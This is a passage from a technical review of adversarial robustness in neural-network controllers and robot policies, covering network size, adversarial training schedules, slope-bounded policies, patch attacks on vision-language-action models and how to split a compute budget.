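| ViT-Base | 86 million | 11.7 / 82.3 | 61.4 / 84.5 | 67.1 / 76.0 | 59.0 / 84.6 | 76.0 / 80.0 |
| ViT-Large | 304 million | 20.8 / 85.9 | 67.1 / 89.6 | 77.4 / 71.0 | 73.9 / 86.3 | 89.7 / 88.9 |

The last column contains the best evidence that larger networks are more robust. Among the transformers, robust accuracy rises from 61.4% to 89.7% as the network grows fourteenfold, and clean accuracy also rises. The pattern is much weaker without weight perturbation. At budget 4, ViT-Base scores below ViT-Small, and ViT-Large beats the smallest transformer by five points, a gap within the spread between runs.

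At budget 4, ResNet50 reaches a robust accuracy of 77.0%, while ResNet101, with nearly twice as many parameters, reaches only 44.4%. Idle pictures make up 44.6% of the original dataset and 41.4% of the new pictures, so a network that answered "idle" to everything would score almost exactly what ResNet101 scored, and no attack could change its answer. ResNet101 probably learned to give the most common answer to every picture. If so, its score results from failed training and does not show what a network with 43 million parameters can represent. The ResNet152 result at the same budget varies by almost ten points between runs, as expected if only some of the five runs failed this way.

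A training schedule that suits one size may cause such a collapse at another. All six networks used the same learning rate, and ResNet152 trained on batches of 32 instead of 64 because it ran out of memory. Using a fixed recipe can easily give misleading results for the larger network, as it did with wide networks on CIFAR-10. The most robust ResNet is the largest one trained with weight perturbation, as Lechner and colleagues point out, but its 78.0% is only one point above ResNet50 trained without it, well within the spread.

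Pretraining also affects the comparison. With ordinary fine-tuning, ViT-Small classified 94.1% of the new pictures correctly and ViT-Base 82.3%, although ViT-Base has four times as many parameters. The two networks' pretrained weights may not have been equally good for this task, in which case the later differences would reflect both those weights and network size.

ViT-Small and ResNet50 are almost equal in size, so they allow a rough comparison of architectures. ResNet50 is more robust at budget 4 and less robust at budget 8 with weight perturbation. Lechner and colleagues see an overall advantage for transformers, but Schott and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bai and others that found transformers are not inherently more robust to adversarial attacks than convolutional networks.

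ViT-Large is more accurate under attack (89.7%) than on clean pictures (88.9%), which is possible because the two figures come from different pictures. The validation pictures share a source with the training pictures, so robust accuracy on new ones could well be lower. The test also used the same kind of attack as the training.

Even with these reservations, ViT-Large's clean accuracy was only about five points below that of the best ordinary network, which had a robust accuracy of 0.8%. Lechner and colleagues conclude from their three tasks that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. That conclusion fits the driving results much better than it fits ViT-Large. They add that still larger transformers with better training methods might close the gap entirely.

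### Laser navigation

For the third task, the training method provides a proof instead of a test against attacks. The controller turns each laser scan into one of seven commands: stay, forward, forward left, forward right, backward, backward left or backward right. Safety-domain training takes a region of inputs that indicate an obstacle ahead and calculates bounds on the network's outputs across that region. It trains the network until these bounds rule out every forward command.

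The method has three levels of strictness, which differ in what counts as an obstacle. A lenient definition requires several neighboring beams to detect something, and a strict one requires only a single beam. Level 0 is ordinary training. Lechner and colleagues changed only the network's width, so this is the cleanest of the three size comparisons. The table gives accuracy on validation scans.

| Safety level | 360,000 parameters | 1.4 million | 3.2 million | 5.7 million |
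|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 84.7% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 76.8% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 52.8% | 53.3% | 53.9% |

At level 1, the three wider networks score between 77.4% and 78.7%. Experiments on the physical robot had suggested that it needs a score above 80%, which no network with a safety guarantee reaches.

Sixteen times as many parameters add 2.2 points of accuracy at level 2 and 2.1 points at level 3. The spread between runs at level 2 is three to five points, so that gain could be chance. The gain at level 3 is more credible because the spread is below one point and accuracy rises at every step. But ordinary training gains 2.0 points from the same increase in width, so the extra parameters seem to make the network slightly more accurate in general, with no particular benefit for safety training.

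Accuracy doesn't jump near the theoretical threshold either. Under the $nd$ rule, the threshold is about 1.46 million parameters, almost exactly the size of the network at the second width. Going from the first width to the second adds 0.5 points of accuracy at level 2 and 1.0 at level 3. The network with 3.2 million parameters is clearly past the threshold, but it scores slightly below the smallest network at level 2.

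This is only weak evidence against the rule, because the rule concerns the network's slope rather than its accuracy. If the scans' effective dimension is below about 133, even the 360,000-parameter network was large enough.

The training settings matter more than the width in this experiment. Weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training, slightly improved the two widest networks under ordinary training. Under safety training at level 2, it cut the accuracy of the 3.2-million-parameter network from 76.1% to 68.4%, with large differences between runs. If only networks with weight decay had been tested, width beyond 1.4 million parameters would have seemed harmful. Every safety-trained network also made 2,000 passes over the data, whatever its width, so the experiment doesn't show whether the wider ones needed more.

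### Network sizes in reinforcement learning

Policies that learn from reward are often far smaller than these networks. The Ant policy, for example, has about 11,000 parameters. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy* (2021) suggests that the limited complexity of commonly used policy networks may contribute to their fragility. It finds that misleading a policy takes much smaller changes to the input than misleading an image classifier.

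Another reason it gives is the training objective. A classifier learns to score the correct label well above the others, while a deep Q-network (DQN) learns to predict each action's return accurately, however close those returns are. The DQN then picks the action with the highest prediction, so when two actions are almost equally good, a small change in the input can swap them. More parameters would not remove this weakness, since even perfect predictions would be close together. The paper's point about network size relies on a finding about classifiers and remains a conjecture for policies.

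*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) tests the effect of network width on agents that learn in a shared environment. Its method, ERNIE, adds a penalty that encourages each policy to respond smoothly to changes in its input. The researchers trained policies with 32, 64, 128 and 256 hidden units. They tuned the penalty separately for each width until all four performed about equally well in a slightly altered environment, and then altered the environment more.

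The policies with 32 and 64 units lost significantly more performance than those with 128 and 256, which were about equally robust. Each width had its own penalty, so an unsuitable setting is a less likely explanation for the difference here than in the gesture experiment. On this task, extra width stopped helping at 128 units, which would be tiny for an image network. The test changed the environment but did not include an attacker who searches for the worst observation, so a learned attacker might still reveal a difference in robustness between the two widest policies.

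Schott and colleagues, by contrast, warn in their survey that larger models can be less robust and that reducing the capacity of the deeper layers can help. They cite only one 2021 paper for this, apparently about image classifiers, so it is weak support for keeping a policy with a few thousand parameters small.

### Smoother policies at the same size

Robustness can also change a great deal while the parameter count stays almost the same. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, built a limit on the slope into the network itself. Each layer $g_i$ has a form that can never increase the distance between two inputs. A chain of such layers can't increase it either, so the network

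$$f(x) = \sqrt{L}\; g_m\big(\cdots g_2(g_1(\sqrt{L}\,x))\big)$$

has a slope of at most $L$, whatever values the weights take during training.

The first task is to swing a pendulum upright and balance it there. The ordinary policy had four layers of 32 units and the bounded policy had four layers of 21, so they had similar numbers of parameters. Without an attack, the bounded policy with $L = 4$ scored −157 and the ordinary policy scored −153.

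Under an attack with a budget of 0.11, measured in straight-line distance, the ordinary policy could not keep the pendulum upright, while the bounded policy did so with small oscillations. The attack was demanding because the simulator is differentiable, so the attacker could follow the gradient of the reward through several steps of motion. The bounded policy also worked when its observations were delayed by 0.1 seconds, but the ordinary policy failed.

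The ordinary policy is vulnerable because it switches abruptly between pushing left and pushing right. Near the switching point, a small error in the observed angle reverses the push. Limiting the policy's slope to at most $L$ smooths the switch, and robustness improved steadily as Barbara and colleagues lowered $L$. But at $L = 3$, the policy controlled the pendulum worse even without an attack, because a network with such a low limit can't represent the fairly sharp switch that the best policy for this task needs.

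They also trained policies for the Atari game Pong, where the score runs from −21 to 21. The table gives the smallest attack that made each policy lose on average, measured first by the total change to the image and then by the largest change to any pixel. "Spectral normalization" and "Sandwich" are two ways of building the layers.

| Policy | Limit on slope | Score without attack | Smallest winning attack, total change | Smallest winning attack, per pixel |
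|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | none | 20.1 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | −19.4 | – | – |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

With a slope limit of 10, the Sandwich policy withstands more than ten times as much total change as the ordinary network and plays almost as well. A policy with spectral normalization and the same limit never learns to win. Spectral normalization divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a bound for the whole network, but this bound is usually much higher than the network's actual steepest slope. The steepest slope that Barbara and colleagues could find was 2.8 with spectral normalization and 6.9 with Sandwich layers.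 The spectrally normalized network is much smoother than the limit requires and can't represent a good Pong player.

The complexity of the functions a network can represent therefore depends on its construction as well as its parameter count. The Pong figures are weaker evidence than the pendulum result. Barbara and colleagues report matching parameter counts only for the pendulum, and their Pong attack maximized the change in the policy's output instead of minimizing the score, so a better attack might succeed with smaller changes to the input.

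Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, used a related design to guarantee individual decisions against attack. Their network, SortRL, gives each action a score that can't change by more than the largest change to any single input value. An attacker who can change each input value by at most $\epsilon$ can therefore lower the best action's score by at most $\epsilon$ and raise any other by at most $\epsilon$. If the best action leads the second best by more than $2\epsilon$, the policy still picks it. Nie and colleagues first trained an ordinary network by reinforcement learning, then trained SortRL to copy its decisions with wide gaps between the scores.

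In the Atari game RoadRunner, an ordinary DQN scored 43,390 points without an attack and 0 under an attack with a budget of 1/255. SortRL scored 43,697 without an attack and 40,905 with a budget of 5/255. The best competing method in that test scored 31,545. At a budget of 1/255, the guarantee covered 99.98% of SortRL's actions.

The design probably explains most of this gain, but size may contribute to SortRL's results elsewhere. On simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, the SortRL policies have five layers of 640 units, which gives them more than a million parameters. Nie and colleagues did not make them the same size as the ordinary policies they copied.

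### Vision-language-action models

The largest robot policies of 2025 and 2026 are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. They build on pretrained models for images and text. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack on three of them in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The attack places a 50 × 50 pixel patch in a 224 × 224 image. The patch is plainly visible, unlike the tiny changes in the earlier experiments. The attack optimizes it to distort the output of the model's image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the rest of the network.

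| Model | Failure rate without a patch | Failure rate with the adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3% | 65% |
| π0 | 15% | 46% |

These are averages over four groups of tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that the differences come from the cameras and the pretraining data. OpenVLA uses only one fixed view, while the other two also use a camera on the robot's wrist. π0's pretraining data included wrist images as well. Size can't explain much of the 35-point gap between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, because the two share an underlying network.

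Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenVLA's image encoder on images containing adversarial patches, leaving its size unchanged. The average failure rate under their attack fell from 100% to 66%, and the failure rate without a patch rose by less than two percentage points. The model still failed 91% of the longest tasks under attack.

Attacks hurt performance on long tasks partly because their effects continue after the attack ends. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of patch to mislead OpenVLA-OFT for two seconds, then removed it and let the model continue. The model completed 36.2% of the long tasks, compared with 89.9% after random movement errors of the same size. They saw a similar effect in the original OpenVLA.

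Neither study isolates the effect of size, because Xu and colleagues compare models that also differ in their cameras and training data, and the two models in the 2026 study share an underlying network. To measure it, experimenters would have to train one architecture at several sizes on the same robot data and optimize a new patch against each model.

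## What longer adversarial training does for controllers

Longer adversarial training usually makes a controller more robust to the attacker in its training loop. It helps less against other attackers, because a policy can learn to beat one opponent or one size of attack and stay weak against the rest. The policy and attacker can also cycle through the same strategies. The most direct evidence on training length comes from Zhang and colleagues, who saved policies for small simulated robots at five points during training and attacked each copy.

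### Alternating training, step by step

Zhang and colleagues' method is ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). The attacker is a second network that receives the robot's true state and outputs a change to every number in the observation. The algorithm clips any change that exceeds the budget. Each round has four steps.

1. The policy acts in the simulator while the current attacker alters its observations. The algorithm records the altered observations, the actions and the rewards.
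2. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the policy to earn more reward. The attacker stays fixed.
3. The updated policy acts again. This time the algorithm records the true states, the attacker's changes and the rewards with their signs reversed.
4. PPO updates the attacker, and the policy stays fixed.

The attacker observes the true state, so it faces an ordinary reinforcement learning task. The policy's task is harder because it receives only altered states and must infer the true one from earlier observations. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained policies with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one time step to the next.

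ATLA uses half of its simulation only to train the attacker. It also took longer to converge. ATLA trained for 5 million steps on the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO, though both trained for 10 million on Ant. Zhang and colleagues add that more steps of ordinary training might slightly improve performance without an attack but have no effect under strong attacks. They give no figures for this, but if it holds generally, only training that includes an attack or a robustness penalty is worth lengthening.

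### Five checkpoints

The checkpoints come from the strongest version of the method, which combines ATLA, an LSTM policy and the penalty on changed actions. The attack is Robust Sarsa, which follows the gradient of a specially trained value estimate. Each cell gives the average reward under attack and then the nominal reward, over 50 episodes.

| Share of training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
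|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 716 / 3,440 | 882 / 989 | 3,986 / 4,525 | 216 / 2,634 |
| 40% | 631 / 1,161 | 1,744 / 3,506 | 3,986 / 5,567 | 1,903 / 4,532 |
| 60% | 1,089 / 3,013 | 739 / 2,203 | 4,911 / 5,955 | 3,040 / 5,007 |
| 80% | 3,181 / 3,569 | 2,550 / 3,803 | 4,571 / 5,956 | 3,040 / 5,127 |
| 100% | 2,244 / 3,291 | 3,239 / 3,842 | 4,806 / 6,300 | 4,136 / 5,393 |

Two pairs of entries look wrong. Ant's rewards under attack at 60% and 80% are identical, including the standard deviation (3,040 ± 241), and so are HalfCheetah's at 20% and 40% (3,986 ± 564). The nominal rewards differ within each pair, so the entries come from different networks, which are very unlikely to have the same mean and standard deviation under attack. The most likely explanation is a copying error. Ant's reward under attack still rises from 216 to 4,136, but the apparent plateau between 60% and 80% may not be real.

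Some of that rise comes from better walking, since Ant's nominal reward doubled over the same period. The rest comes from greater robustness. Ant kept 8% of its nominal reward under attack at the first checkpoint and 77% at the last. HalfCheetah's share fell from 88% to 76%. If the first HalfCheetah entry is correct, that controller was already fairly robust after a million steps, and the remaining four million mostly made it run faster.

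Hopper's reward under attack peaked at 3,181 and then fell to 2,244. The drop is about seven times its standard error, so chance variation across the 50 episodes doesn't explain it. But it happened in one training run, and Hopper's nominal reward had collapsed and recovered earlier in that run. The attack may also have missed a weakness at the 80% checkpoint. A learned attacker later cut the final Hopper policy's reward to 1,772, below the 2,244 in the table, but the earlier checkpoints were not tested against that attacker.

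For each setup, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies and kept the one with median robustness at the end of training. The final row is therefore typical, but the earlier rows follow that same policy and may not be. Checkpoints from all 21 would show whether Hopper policies tend to peak early or this one happened to. A checkpoint saved at 40% of training also isn't quite the same as a run planned to stop there, because a shorter run might use different learning rates.

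Still, the Ant column gives a rough estimate of $D_P$, the number of samples a network needs to reach robust performance $P$. Reaching a reward of 3,000 under this attack takes between 4 and 6 million steps, provided that the 60% entry is the correct one of the pair. This estimate covers only one reward level for one network, so testing whether a larger network needs fewer steps would require the same measurement at several sizes.

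### How much of the gain comes from the attacker

The final scores show the attacker's effect separately from that of the rest of the method. The table gives the lowest average reward under any of the six attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran on the first Ant policies.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Ordinary, LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
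| Against weak gradient attacks | 291 | 733 | 447 | −672 |
| Penalty only | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

On Ant, ten million steps against a learned attacker only improved the ordinary policy from walking backwards to standing roughly still. The penalty alone did far better with the same number of steps. Ant's climb to 4,136 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the penalty was active throughout and probably accounts for most of the gain. On the other three robots, the comparison somewhat favors ATLA, because it had 2.5 times as many steps as ordinary training, while the policies with only the penalty used the ordinary settings.

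The penalty's benefit is also limited. On Hopper, the policy with only the penalty did slightly better than plain ATLA, but no penalty weight made it match the ATLA policies with an LSTM, and the largest weight cut the nominal reward to 1,436. Training against a weak attacker can be worse than training without one. Hopper policies trained against simple gradient attacks did worse than ordinary ones.

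The same table comes close to a crossed experiment, with a plain network and an LSTM each trained with and without an attacker. By the published layer sizes, the LSTM policy for Ant has about 40,000 parameters before its output layer, against 11,000 for the plain network. Switching to the LSTM changed little without an attacker in training, but helped on all four robots with one. On Walker2d, for example, ATLA added 1,127 points to the plain network and 1,960 to the LSTM, though the spread between episodes was about a thousand points for both ATLA policies. These results fit the idea that capacity and adversarial training complement each other, but the LSTM also adds memory, which is useful against false observations whatever the size of the network. Testing a plain network with 40,000 parameters would have helped separate the effect of size from that of memory.

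### Fitting one attacker

ATLA trains against a single attacker that keeps changing. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that using only one adversary is itself a weakness. Their adversary adds a disturbance to the robot's action, not its observation, so the threat differs from ATLA's.

In the paper's example, a robot has to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always chooses north, the robot learns to lean north. It still leans when the wind stops and may fall, and wind from the south makes a fall more likely. Making the adversary random doesn't help much, because a standard adversary policy draws its actions from a bell curve around one value. A wide bell curve teaches the robot that the wind cancels out on average. Such an adversary can't represent a strong, steady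 wind that might come from either side.

Vinitsky and colleagues train against a population of $n$ adversaries that start from different random weights. For each episode the algorithm picks one at random, which gives the objective

$$\max_\theta \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; \pi_\theta,\, \phi_i\Big],$$

where $\phi_i$ are the weights of adversary $i$. PPO updates the policy on every episode and each adversary only on its own. If the policy over-adapts to one adversary, the others can profit by pushing in a different direction.

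Vinitsky and colleagues found that training against a single adversary on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant did not reliably improve robustness, and that new adversaries could easily exploit the resulting policy. Policies trained against a population of adversaries withstood new ones. They also performed better under changes in the robot's mass and friction, which no adversary had produced in training.

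Training a policy against a population of adversaries doesn't need more simulation than training against one, because the adversaries share the episodes. With three adversaries and 9 million steps, each adversary gets about 3 million. Vinitsky and colleagues expected diminishing returns from larger populations, because no single adversary would train long enough to become dangerous. For a fixed number of steps, adding adversaries increases their variety but gives each one less training to become strong. More steps ease this tradeoff, so longer training is more valuable with a population than with one adversary. Programs that play Go face a similar problem in repeated rounds of attack and defence.

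### Fitting one attack budget

A policy can also specialise in the size of the attack it trains against. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) took a HalfCheetah policy with 20 million steps of ordinary training and trained it for another 30 million under attack. Policies trained against a constant attack budget became robust at that budget, but the robustness carried over poorly to much smaller or larger attacks. Policies trained against budgets drawn at random from a range were robust more broadly.

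Attacking at a constant strength has another drawback in reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot has to cross a narrow bridge to reach its goal. Scrambling its observations in an open field does little harm because it has room to recover, but the same scrambling on the bridge may make the crossing impossible. The robot then never collects the reward and learns nothing from further training under that attack.

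Schott and colleagues adjust the strength to the situation. They train a network to predict the return from a given state under an attack of a given size. The algorithm then looks for the largest attack that still leaves a fraction $\alpha$ of what is at stake:

$$Q_{\text{attacked}} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\, Q_{\text{nominal}}.$$

If the policy's expected score is 1,000 points without an attack and 200 under the strongest one, $\alpha = 0.6$ permits any attack that keeps the expected score at 680 or above. The algorithm samples attack strength from a distribution that exceeds this limit only 1% of the time, so most training attacks are much milder.

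The policy trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ beat those trained with constant or random budgets over most of the tested range, and it also did better without an attack. Policies tuned for a particular attack strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength. All the fine-tuned policies had 30 million adversarial steps, so the differences come from what those steps contained. The evidence is limited to one robot, three training runs per setting and fairly simple attacks. Schott and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the finished policies, and the results on the earlier robots suggest that such an attacker could do much more damage.

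### When policy and attacker go in circles

Even an attacker of the right strength may not lead the policy anywhere. Take a game in which the policy picks a number $x$ and the attacker picks $y$, both between −1 and 1, and the policy's reward is $xy$. Against the best attacker, a given $x$ earns $-|x|$, so the most robust choice is $x = 0$. Let both sides take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time:

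$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta\, x_t.$$

Then $x^2 + y^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2$ at every step. $x$ and $y$ spiral away from zero until they hit the limits, and longer training only makes the policy worse. If the attacker instead responds fully before each policy step, with $y = -1$ whenever $x$ is positive and $y = 1$ whenever it is negative, the policy moves towards zero by $\eta$ per step and then stays within $\eta$ of it.

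Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, prove that the same remedy works in a much broader class of games. They call it timescale separation, because the attacker has to learn much faster than the policy. They measure the weakness of a policy $\pi$ by its exploitability, which is minus its expected return against the best attacker. After $T$ policy updates,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Expl}(\pi_t) \;\le\; \min_{\pi} \mathrm{Expl}(\pi) + \delta .$$

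If the attacker finds its best response before every policy update, the number of policy updates $T$ grows as $1/\delta^2$. Halving the error $\delta$ takes four times as many updates, each with a fully trained attacker. In the version that needs less computation per update, both sides take single gradient steps, with step sizes proportional to $\delta^8$ for the policy and $\delta^4$ for the attacker. Halving the error then requires steps 16 times smaller for the attacker and 256 times smaller for the policy.

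The guarantee comes with conditions that the walking robots do not meet.

- The policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. It can represent any behavior, so capacity is never the obstacle.
- The required number of updates grows with the number of states. It also grows with a "mismatch coefficient", which is large when play often reaches states that are rare as starting positions.
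- The bound holds for the average over all updates. The last policy could be worse than the average.
- The attacker acts through another player in the game and cannot falsify observations.

In theory, long training is enough to make a controller robust if the network can represent any policy and the attacker keeps adapting as the policy changes. A small network may not meet the first condition, and the theorem doesn't establish how large the network must be.

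Liu and colleagues experimented with Kuhn Poker, a card game small enough for a computer to calculate the attacker's best response exactly. Training against that exact response gave the least exploitable policy, and training against an attacker that learned fast enough gave one almost as hard to exploit. In RoboSumo, a wrestling contest between simulated robots, the policy's score oscillated when the policy and attacker learned at the same speed, but settled quickly when the attacker learned faster. Liu and colleagues then trained new attackers against the finished policies. These attackers did worse against the policy trained with a faster attacker than against policies from equal-speed training or from two common methods of training a policy against copies of itself.

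Four training runs are too few to show whether Hopper's late decline under ATLA is this kind of cycling, but the learning rates don't fit that explanation well. In the version with the checkpoints, the attacker's learning rate was three times the policy's on Hopper and equal to it on Ant, yet Ant improved steadily and Hopper did not.

### Robust overfitting and fresh experience

Image classifiers have a further problem with long training, called robust overfitting. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed on four image datasets that, beyond a certain point, adversarial training continues to reduce the error on attacked training images while the error on attacked new images rises. Ordinary training suffers much less from overfitting, which is why practitioners often train for as long as they can. In the paper's experiments, stopping early matched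 the gains of nearly all the newer variants of adversarial training, and other remedies such as data augmentation did not clearly improve on it on their own.

Reinforcement learning should be less prone to overfitting because a small network can hardly memorize millions of fresh states, but a policy can still run out of new attacks to learn from. A policy that has faced one attacker in ten million different positions may still withstand only that attacker, as Vinitsky and colleagues found. Some algorithms, including the one used to train the HalfCheetah policies with adjustable attacks, also train many times on stored experience, so not all the states they train on are fresh.

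Controllers that learn from a fixed dataset don't have this protection. Lechner and colleagues trained their gesture classifier on only about 1,800 pictures, so robust overfitting is a real possibility, and longer training could easily have made the robot's networks worse.

Hopper's decline might be overfitting too, but a single curve isn't enough to tell overfitting from cycling or an unlucky run. A proper test would take checkpoints from many runs and measure each against both the attacker from training and several new ones. If the score against the training attacker kept rising while the score against the new ones fell, the policy would be overfitting to its attacker. ATLA's published checkpoints contain only one attack score each.

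### Changes that no attacker made

Robustness to an attacker doesn't guarantee robustness to ordinary changes. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari policies on images with natural-looking alterations, such as different brightness, blur or a slight rotation. Policies from ordinary training were more robust to these changes than those from the leading adversarial training methods. Adversarial training also made all of Lechner and colleagues' driving networks perform worse in autumn and at night.

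A slight rotation moves the edges of objects and changes many pixels by far more than the usual budget, so adversarial training never covered it, which makes this result less surprising. Korkmaz compared training methods rather than training lengths, so the result doesn't establish that a policy steadily loses robustness to natural changes as adversarial training goes on. The mass and friction tests of Vinitsky and colleagues even suggest the opposite, although they changed the robot's body and not its camera image.

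### Worst-case values without an attacker

If half of the simulation goes to training an attacker, removing the attacker is an obvious way to save. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) do this in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, with a method called WocaR-RL. Alongside the usual value estimate, they train a second network to predict the return under the worst attack:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

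Here $A(s')$ contains every action that some allowed false observation could make the policy take in the next state $s'$. The algorithm finds these actions by calculating bounds on the policy's output, so it doesn't need to run an attack in the simulator. Suppose the current reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and an attacker could make the policy take either an action worth 10 or one worth 2. The worst-case value is then 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Training aims to raise both this value and the ordinary one.

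The second estimate learns from the same experience as the policy. ATLA splits its simulation equally between policy and attacker, so this method needs half as much simulation for the same number of policy samples, although the bounds add some computation. Liang and colleagues report results at least as good as earlier methods under strong attacks, with much more efficient training. The main risk is a loose bound, where $A(s')$ includes actions that no real attack could cause. The estimate is then too pessimistic, and the policy becomes needlessly cautious.

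### Reusing a defence on another task

For large robot models, it may be possible to skip most of the adversarial training. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenVLA-OFT, the vision-language-action model that Xu and colleagues attacked with a printed-style patch. They had a separate copy of the model for each of the four groups of LIBERO tasks. They adversarially fine-tuned the image encoders of two copies, those for the Spatial and Object groups, for 50,000 steps. Subtracting the old encoder weights from the new ones gives an update $\Delta$, and adding $\Delta$ to the encoder of a copy for another group transfers the defence without further training.

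Averaging the two updates weakens them. They point in almost unrelated directions (their cosine similarity is 0.09), so the average $\bar\Delta$ has a length of only 7.8, while the originals have an average length of 10.6. The method stretches the average back to the original length:

$$\Delta_{\text{transfer}} = \frac{10.6}{7.84}\,\bar\Delta \approx 1.35\,\bar\Delta .$$

The table gives success rates with patches on both camera images. "Old patch" means a patch optimized against the undefended model, and "new patch" means one optimized for 50,000 steps against the defended model.

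| Defence | Goal: no attack | Goal: old patch | Goal: new patch | Long: no attack | Long: old patch | Long: new patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Spatial update only | 93.0% | 87.2% | 72.6% | 90.2% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Plain average | 94.6% | 76.6% | 61.4% | 90.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| Stretched average | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
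| Own adversarial training | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

The transferred defence performs nearly as well as 50,000 steps of training on the task itself. It does slightly better on the long tasks under new patches, but the difference is within the noise of 500 episodes. Scaling the update to twice the plain average reduces success under the old patch to 74.2% and 54.4%, and also reduces performance without an attack.

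How much training transfer saves depends on how many policies need protection. Training all four copies separately takes 200,000 steps. Training two and transferring to the other two takes 100,000, and each additional task then adds almost no training. Transfer saves nothing if only one policy needs protection and no related policy has already been defended. The copies must also share an architecture and a starting point, because otherwise the same weight may have a different function in each.

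A transferred defence tends to fail against the same attacks as the original. On the Goal tasks with the older OpenVLA, it raised success under the patch attack from 0% to 59.2%, but success was only 2.0% under a different attack that disrupts the model's attention. Adversarial training on the Goal tasks themselves gave a similar 2.8% under that second attack, so those 50,000 steps protected against one kind of patch and almost nothing else. When the source copies were trained with a defence that covers both attacks, success with the transferred update reached 72.4% and 71.8%.

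Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with the model π0 on a physical robot arm, running 100 trials for each of four tasks. A printed patch cut average success from 68.0% to 20.3%. The transferred defence raised it to 45.8%, and adversarial training on each task raised it to 48.5%.

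## Dividing a compute budget between network size and training

A larger network and a longer training run draw on the same compute budget. The best way to divide it depends on how well more of one can make up for less of the other, and can be calculated from a simple formula for the loss under attack. So far researchers have measured the best division only for policies that are not under attack.

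### Curves of equal robust performance

Many combinations of network size and training length reach the same robust performance. On a graph of training samples against network size, these combinations form a curve. Substitution means moving along this curve to a larger network trained on fewer samples.

To calculate such curves, we need a formula for the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes for different lengths of time and fitted their losses with

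$$L = E + \frac{A}{M^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}.$$

They measured size by the parameter count, but here $M$ is the compute per sample, as in the earlier compute formula, and $D$ is the number of samples. For a policy, $L$ could be the share of the attainable reward that it fails to earn under a stated attack. $E$ is the loss that remains however large the network is and however long it trains. The size term $A/M^a$ is the extra loss from too small a network, and the training term $B/D^b$ is the extra loss from too little training. The positive constants $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ have to be estimated from experiments.

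Both terms are positive, so neither can cancel the other. With unlimited training, the loss still can't fall below $E + A/M^a$. Reaching a target loss $L_0$ therefore requires both

$$M > \Big(\frac{A}{L_0 - E}\Big)^{1/a} \quad\text{and}\quad D > \Big(\frac{B}{L_0 - E}\Big)^{1/b}.$$

A policy cannot reach the target if its network is below the size limit or its training run is below the sample limit, no matter how large the other is. This conclusion depends on the assumed formula, which fits language models well but remains a guess for policies under attack.

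### The best split of a fixed budget

Leave out the cost of the attack for now, so that $C = MD$. Replacing $D$ with $C/M$ gives

$$L = E + A\,M^{-a} + B\,M^{b}\,C^{-b}.$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to $M$ is zero, which is where

$$\frac{aA}{M^a} = \frac{bB}{D^b}.$$

Solving for size and samples gives

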